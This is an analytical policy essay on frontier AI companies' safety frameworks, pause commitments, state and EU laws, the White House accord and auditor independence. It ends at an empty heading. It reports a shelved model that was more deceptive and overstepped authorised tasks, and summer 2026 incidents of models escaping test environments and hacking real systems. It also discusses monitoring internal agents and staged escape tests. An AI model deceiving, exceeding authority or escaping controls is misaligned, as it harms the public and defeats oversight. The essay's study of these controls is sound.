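At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four others joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

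### Promises to pause

The most demanding part of a framework is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model under certain conditions. In December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. But four leading developers have weakened their promises, mostly by making them depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, arranged safeguards in levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations, described below.

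OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Its 2025 version still required safeguards during development for models with critical capabilities, but OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

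Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model neared a danger threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment, or add other protections. In 2025 it warned that its use of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In an earlier framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development." Meta has since published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks.

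The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own. This was one of the findings of its index, which graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

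| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The graders aren't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its worries. Each grader could weight the indicators freely, and the institute keeps individual grades secret, so readers can't see how far the graders disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that, like Mistral, let customers download and adapt their models.

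A panel with different views might well have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new wording of a promise. Anthropic's framework ranked first even though the institute urged the company to restore its earlier commitment on pausing, so a framework can lose its strongest promise and still be more detailed than its competitors'.

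### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic publishes each version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a list of changes, which makes its record easier to follow than most. The July 2026 edition lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

Some of Anthropic's early policy changes relaxed rules soon after the company had found them awkward, or shortly before it had to meet them. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, and the next version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three. The company argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third safety level (ASL-3) to a model, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to guard against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that model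 theft by a few such employees mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 addressed. Both explanations are reasonable, but the company itself decided whether they justified the changes.

The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. It dropped Anthropic's commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under this commitment, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version also replaced lists of controls for future, more dangerous models with a description of the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about those models' safety.

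Anthropic kept much of the rest of the policy, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for employees to report breaches, and the rule that the board must approve changes. It also promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before.

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the danger worth accepting. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The new version also adds a roadmap of dated safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and "not hard commitments." The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations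 "unilaterally."

By Anthropic's own account, its roadmap has had some effect. One goal was to build a method that finds ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company, which both set the goal and judged the result, met it in October, almost three months early.

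#### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons. Its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. The federal government had shown little interest in AI safety rules. Some of the safeguards that later models would need might be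 impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible."

Anthropic could have nominally kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's purpose. When a company openly retreats from a commitment, outsiders can at least see what it has dropped.

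The company also argued that the old policy had worked. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to develop better filters, which it did at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers had since drawn on the idea.

#### The critics' reply

In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises deserved trust. He also asks about the rest of the industry: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

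Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." But competitors were already racing ahead in 2023, when the company made its commitment to pause. Such a commitment is most useful when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close. If that is also when the commitment lapses, it gives the public little protection.

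Critics sometimes underrate Anthropic's argument about the consequences of pausing alone. A pause by one company might achieve little if three others released equally dangerous models a month later. Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on how much Anthropic's research and example improve its rivals' behaviour. Nobody has measured that improvement, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing it is big.

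#### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then at least match their precautions. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor is careless about that risk.

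The second promise gets weaker as more companies catch up. Suppose Anthropic has an independent 70 per cent chance of finding strong evidence of good precautions at each close rival. The promise then applies 70 per cent of the time with one rival, but only about 24 per cent with four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

If several companies make promises like this, all of them pausing and none of them pausing would both be stable outcomes, because each company would be keeping its promise either way. The Future of Life Institute saw the same problem in more recent statements by Anthropic and OpenAI supporting a possible slowdown. Their support depended on several companies in different countries stopping together on terms everyone could verify, and no company offered to stop first.

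Later changes in 2026 had mixed effects. In April Anthropic made clear that it might still pause when the policy didn't require it. The same month it increased independent oversight by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read the complete Risk Reports. Now the company has to show them to only 200 employees and can give the rest a lightly edited version. Anthropic said that some information was too sensitive for a growing workforce, but fewer people may now be able to notice if the public report leaves out something important.

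The July version was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

#### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The policy's most serious threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it if automation doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, in papers for its stock-market listing, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, compares this statement with Anthropic's other documents. The day before the statement, Anthropic had published an assessment finding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the statement concerns the company's overall direction.

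METR's review of an earlier Risk Report shows how close the judgement can be. Anthropic had told the public in August that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2." METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR also said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

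Anthropic changed the rules for this threshold less than nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold. It said it was still "evaluating the implications." The old policy required a pause if the company reached a threshold without the required safeguards, while under the new one, doing so leads mainly to more monitoring of the company's own AI development, ambitious security research, and reports with outside review.

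### Two companies that held models back

Companies sometimes delay models at their own expense. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

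As far as anyone has reported, no law forced OpenAI to hold the model back, so the case is good evidence that an internal test can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep to its framework when safety and commercial interest conflict more sharply. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to release it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was also short. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that mostly endangered other people, for instance by making it easier to build a weapon. A single reported refusal also doesn't show how many models passed that should have failed.

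Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November, but reports differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's public release and limits on employees' use of it. Johnson quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough. It had also held back full internal use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said the company might extend the six weeks if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

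Anthropic chose to delay without having announced that either of its policy's conditions for a delay had been met. Amodei described the decision as proactive and said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. A company can therefore pause even after weakening its promise to do so. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the managers who chose it want, and competitors can't rely on it when deciding whether to delay too.

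It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. The company had listed its shares that month, and they rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. In the days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the listing. The six-week delay may have pleased both investors and some critics, so it is a poor guide to how the company would treat a year-long pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable," though he wanted the industry to slow down.

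Frameworks have not prevented serious lapses. Johnson reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. The four companies named here all had frameworks. Those frameworks may have prevented worse lapses, but nobody has a comparison that could show whether they did.

### What the law now requires

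California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this voluntary practice into a legal duty. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most capable models. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company defines its danger thresholds, but the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

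SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework, but it doesn't stop the company from weakening that framework. If the company makes a material change, it has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the public learns when the framework gets weaker.

A company can also keep its legal duty separate from its best-known promises. Anthropic meets SB 53 and similar laws partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, while it still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. To know whether a particular promise is enforceable, an outsider has to find out which document contains it.

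A company that writes its own legal standard can benefit from writing it vaguely, and can revise the wording later. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have safeguards against its own misbehavior. As *Fortune* reported at the time, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

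California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small penalty for companies of this size. Even if a company were certain to be caught, a $1 million penalty would be trivial compared with the $3 billion that waiting cost the company in the earlier example. A company would probably worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Illinois has passed a law on frontier AI. These laws give a company another reason to keep a framework even if its managers lose interest. Like SB 53, New York's law largely lets the company decide how strict its framework is.

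The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they are doing so. Companies that sign it must write a framework with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so they can't satisfy the code with a general statement that they take safety seriously. However, they still decide where each tier begins.

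Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. In principle, the Commission could reject a framework as too weak. California's attorney general can't do that under SB 53 if the framework covers the required subjects and the company follows it. It is still unclear how strict the Commission will be.

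#### Federal attempts to override the states

The American requirements could disappear before they have much effect. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block state AI regulation without creating federal rules to replace it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

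A year later Congress was still arguing about whether to override state AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that newer proposals at least offer some federal regulation in return for overriding state laws. He would let Congress override states only on specific matters that the federal law already covers. Amodei similarly wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling." The Democrats won control of the House in November, and their leader had promised in September to make AI regulation a priority.

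Amodei wants Congress to require independent audits and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which the White House accord also encourages. He also suggested that CAISSI could have the legal power to decide when a developer must pause. A developer could then no longer avoid a pause by rewriting its own framework, but the pause would depend on CAISSI, which has a small budget, an acting director and a political superior who can tell it what to publish.

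## AI safety standards kept by industry groups and nonprofits

A company can rewrite its own safety framework when the framework becomes inconvenient. An outside organisation's standard should be harder to change, because changing it requires agreement from other companies or from people who don't work for any of them. Several industry groups and nonprofits already write AI safety guidance or test models, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. None of these outsiders can stop a release, and many of them depend on the companies for money, access to models or both.

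### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Membership was open only to organisations that build and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety, according to Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined later.

Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. In American tax law it is a business league, the category that covers trade associations, but it says it doesn't lobby. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, lobbied for oil companies while writing their safety standards. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the people who oversee the Forum's safety work probably also help to shape what their companies ask of governments. The Forum's *Annual Report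 FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, and at least four of them work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy.

An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* described a plan for a global advisory board with members from universities and civil society. The newer version leaves out this plan.

The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum doesn't publish how much each member paid, but equal shares in 2025 would have been $500,000 each, a trivial sum for companies of this size.

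Most of what the Forum publishes is advice. Its technical reports cover how to test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors, and a company that ignores them breaks no promise to the Forum. The closest thing to a binding standard is the conditions in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. A member must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and must have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment." It must also support outside research and help to fund the Forum for at least three years.

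Applicants must provide evidence that they meet the Forum's membership conditions, so the Forum can turn a company away. But it has published no procedure for removing a member that stops meeting them. Members can also weaken their safety commitments considerably without breaking the conditions. All four developers that weakened their promises to pause belong to the Forum, and none of them broke a condition by doing so, because the conditions say only that a review "may" lead to a delay.

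#### A fund that changed hands

The Forum has already taken over a program from an institution that was closing. In late 2023, the Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors created the $12 million AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund and gave $4 million to 12 recipients in the first round. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients.

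The handover worked because the donors had already committed the money and giving out grants takes few staff. But it moved decisions about independent research from an outside body to one that the developers govern. The Forum's report gives no sign that the Forum has steered money away from awkward subjects, and some of the second round went to research on biosecurity and AI agents. Still, a grant-maker could reject proposals that might embarrass its members, and outsiders would see only the list of winners.

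### METR, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI

METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. It is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. A company therefore can't punish METR by withholding fees, but it can deny METR access to its models. METR publishes *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lets readers compare what companies have promised.

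METR's only sanction is bad publicity, and it can check only what a company agrees to show it. Even its review of Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report had to leave out some of the evidence.

MLCommons is a consortium of chip makers, AI developers and academics, funded partly by members' dues. It is best known for tests of how fast computers run AI models. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a test that gives a chatbot thousands of prompts and grades it on how often it gives harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime and hate speech. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. A company that gets a bad grade might lose some customers. But the test measures only what a chatbot writes. A model that refuses every harmful request can still break out of a test environment when it works as an agent.

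The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016 by Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, includes companies, academics, news organisations and campaign groups. Its 2023 guidance on deploying general-purpose models recommends safety practices based on how capable a model is and how openly its developer releases it. The Partnership doesn't audit companies or penalise them for ignoring the guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' behaviour. When a campaign group leaves, the Partnership loses no major source of funding, but it loses some of the independence that distinguishes it from a trade association.

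### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of the document's two pages is signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord followed incidents that summer in which models escaped from test environments.

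Under the agreement, each company should have four layers of protection. It should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure problems get fixed.

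Suppose a company has software that raises an alarm when a model under test tries to reach the internet. The internal team stages 100 escape attempts, and the alarm catches 80. The outside auditor repeats the exercise with methods the team hadn't thought of, and the alarm catches only 55. The board committee hears both figures and asks the managers when they will fix the alarm. If all three do their jobs, the company learns about a weakness before a model exploits it.

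A company has to decide what its internal audit team should examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes risks in a model, such as dangerous capabilities or unreliable tests, from risks in the systems around it, such as poor access controls and logging. A team that examined only the model could miss poor access controls in the test environment.

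Commercial pressure can influence an internal team long before an outside auditor arrives. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The report, which Duball summarises in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cited emails in which executives called for faster testing. A board committee could help, but only if someone tells it that staff have objected.

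#### No penalties

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." Trump doubted that outsiders could do much, because the models are so complex. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but promised to carry them out regardless.

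Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path to self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which uses the agreement's other name and was published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono also noted that the agreement left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took the opposite view, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm.

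#### The dates set in December

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

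The dates are an improvement, because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. But each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The contract may then describe the work so vaguely that the company can narrow it later. An auditor could also use that month to argue for stricter standards. That would help, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped to write.

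### Who would do each job

The White House accord involves several organisations but makes none of them its steward. As a result, too many organisations are candidates for some of a steward's usual jobs, while there are no candidates for others.

| Job | Who would do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The signatories, who promised to meet regularly and set standards; each company also writes its own minimum | A common text, and someone to settle disagreements |
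| Checking | An internal team and an outside auditor at each company | Rules on who qualifies, what they examine, when they finish and what they publish |
| Sanctioning | Nobody | Any penalty for failing an audit or skipping one |
| Revising | Nobody in particular | A schedule, and a person or body responsible for keeping it |

#### Too many possible writers

On 4 December, a day after the companies agreed on their dates, the Frontier Model Forum announced a technical committee. Such a committee has plenty to define. Two companies could both say that they monitor their models, even if one monitors every action its internal AI agents take and the other samples 1 per cent of them and reads the results a week later. An auditor needs to know what share of actions the company must check, how quickly somebody must respond to an alarm, and how many staged escape attempts the monitoring system may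 miss.

Nvidia and xAI signed the agreement but weren't among the Forum's six members in 2025, while Amazon and Microsoft were members but didn't sign. If the membership hasn't changed, Nvidia and xAI would have to accept definitions from a group they don't fund or govern, and Amazon and Microsoft would help write rules they haven't promised to follow.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering a self-regulatory body, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in mid-September. The companies hope to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

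*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed body reportedly modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, but it gets that power from the law. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to sell securities to the American public, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. An AI company that disliked a fine from a voluntary authority could resign and keep selling its models. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, which would have made the authority more like FINRA.

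Nvidia leads a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. More than 30 companies joined it in July 2026, after a breach involving an OpenAI agent, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Companies that let customers download their models may reasonably want different safeguards than companies that keep theirs private. But a developer with several groups to choose from could join the one with the easiest standard and tell customers it follows industry practice.

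Governments have offered technical help. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, proposes working with developers on voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute has tested frontier models for three years, often in partnership with the companies, which don't pay its staff. It would be a good candidate to revise the standards, but the signatories would have to agree to let a foreign government agency do it. CAISI, the American office, would be the more obvious choice if its political superiors let it publish freely.

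#### Penalties from elsewhere

A careless company still risks legal trouble, even though the agreement contains no sanction. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned investors in its listing papers that it might face unpredictable legal claims. A company that falsely claimed to have been audited could also get into trouble for deceiving its customers, as TRUSTe did over its missed annual checks.

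These penalties apply to harm and false statements but not to weak standards, so a company that hired a lenient auditor, described the audit accurately and had no accident would pay nothing. In that case, the compliance condition depends mostly on b, the company's own benefit from safer models. That benefit is considerable for controls that stop a model from hacking its developer's customers, but much smaller for safeguards against a disaster that would mainly hurt other people.

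### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the agreement's biggest gap is that it calls for independent assessment without defining who may carry it out, what independence requires or how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore fulfil the commitment with a rigorous examination and another with a short visit. An auditor might agree to a narrow scope, find no problems within it and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. An auditor might also assess controls it had helped to design.

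Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and her remedies include accreditation, which her firm already has. Stricter rules would probably bring Schellman business and keep some competitors out. But anyone can confirm the gap from the agreement's reported terms. She also warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers, even though a firm like hers would earn more from expensive audits.

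Shortly before the signing, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders proposed conditions for evaluators' independence in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, no frontier AI company would own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it. Evaluators would control what they write and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Each company would host several evaluators, who could publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.

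These conditions would rule out the crudest conflicts, but even when the fee is flat, a client can base its decision to renew the contract on the auditor's findings. The problem may be worse in AI than in other industries because there are so few clients. If an auditing firm earns $4 million a year from each of three of the six signatories, a report that drives one away costs the firm a third of this income. TRUSTe was lenient even though it had more than 1,500 members and losing any one of them would have made little difference to it.

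Someone other than the company could choose the auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, factories picked and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even when it was higher. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experimenters made these changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed, and Gujarat had a regulator who could punish polluters. The experiment is still strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the firm they audit doesn't control their pay.

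The signatories could set up something similar without a law. Each could pay into a fund, and a body the companies didn't control could assign auditors from an approved list. Six audits a year at $4 million each would cost $24 million, which is eight times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue but affordable for the signatories. Companies have some good reasons to want a say in who audits them, since an auditor may see trade secrets or details of unpatched flaws. Letting a company reject a named auditor for a stated reason would address most of these concerns.

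#### How deep an audit should go

An auditor who can only query a finished model can't learn much about how the developer uses it internally. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies supported embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these assessments begin with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security, and the models' alignment. The assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns.

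Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, has suggested organising evaluations around the developer's claims. For example, a company would state that its monitoring would catch a model trying to copy itself, and the evaluators would try to prove it wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo also offers a monitoring product. An evaluator that sold much of such a product to the developers it assessed would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business, so the pool of fully independent experts may be small.

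In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale of four assurance levels that would let outsiders tell a deep audit from a shallow one. The levels range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Under the White House accord, a company could hire an auditor for work at any of these levels, or below them. If each signatory had to publish its level, customers could at least compare the companies. One weakness of the proposal, shared by every other plan here, is that a company can decline to take part.

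### What industry stewards do well

AI companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write a good standard. Their staff know how a model behaved during training, which safeguards failed in testing and what it costs to monitor thousands of agents. Outsiders writing a standard alone might require something useless or impossible. The Frontier Model Forum brings company staff together with outside biosafety specialists about every two months, and these meetings contributed to guidance on when a model's biological capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

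Industry groups can also move fast. The six companies agreed on their first deadlines about nine weeks after signing and gave themselves four more weeks to hire auditors. OSHA's proposal to replace its 1969 forklift standard had still not become a final rule after more than four years. New AI models appear every few months, so a rule that took four years to write would probably be obsolete by the time it took effect.

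The best argument for industry groups may be that they let companies share confidential information. If one developer finds a trick that gets past the safeguards on most companies' models, it should warn the others without telling the public. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about such weaknesses, about threats such as attempted theft, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has also published advice on which results of biological tests belong in public reports, which should go only to trusted experts, and which should stay private. A company may be more willing to admit a failure to such a group than to a newspaper or a regulator that could fine it.

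INPO, the nuclear utilities' safety body, had the same advantages and a good record. But it could also turn to a regulator with the power to shut down a reactor, and no AI industry group has a comparable regulator to turn to. The need for expertise and secrecy supports letting companies help write standards and share warnings. It is a much weaker reason to let a company choose who judges it, because an outside auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement.

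### If a company leaves

The White House accord has no penalties, so a signatory could leave at any time without paying a fine. The other five signatories' promises would still stand, and they might keep them, because none of the reported commitments depends on what the others do. This makes the accord more durable than the newer promises to pause, which lapse when a close rival is careless.

The protection these standards provide is more fragile than compliance with them, because one careless developer can cause a disaster even if the others are careful. Suppose working controls reduce each company's chance of causing a disaster in a given year from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and that these chances are independent. If all six companies comply, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶). If one drops its controls, the chance more than doubles, to about 14 per cent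 (1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.9).

If one company left, others might also follow. Controls and audits take time and staff, so a company that left could release models slightly sooner, which would put those that stayed at a greater disadvantage. But leaving would draw attention, and the company might have to explain to customers why it no longer wanted an auditor. Companies seem more likely to neglect the standards quietly than to leave openly, since they can remain signatories, hire undemanding auditors and never publish the reports.

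### If the Forum loses its funding

If the Frontier Model Forum ran short of money, its reports would stay online, as the texts of underfunded organizations usually do. Its expert meetings and work on new guidance would probably stop. Members could still warn each other about threats, but they would need another trusted forum for this, and without one their lawyers might worry about competitors exchanging information.

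Members must fund the Forum for at least three years, which gives it some protection against a sudden loss of funding. If that period began when the Forum did, it ended for the four founders in July 2026. If members pay equal shares, each pays about $500,000, so they are unlikely to leave to save money. They may be more tempted to move their money and staff to the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This could be an improvement if the new body had real powers to check its members. But if the Forum shrank before the new body was ready, auditors would be relying on definitions that nobody was maintaining.

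The companies' audits would continue if the Forum weakened, because each company pays for its own, but this arrangement makes the audits more dependent on what the companies want. METR could also continue, since it has separate donors, although it would still need the companies to give it access.

### If the White House loses interest

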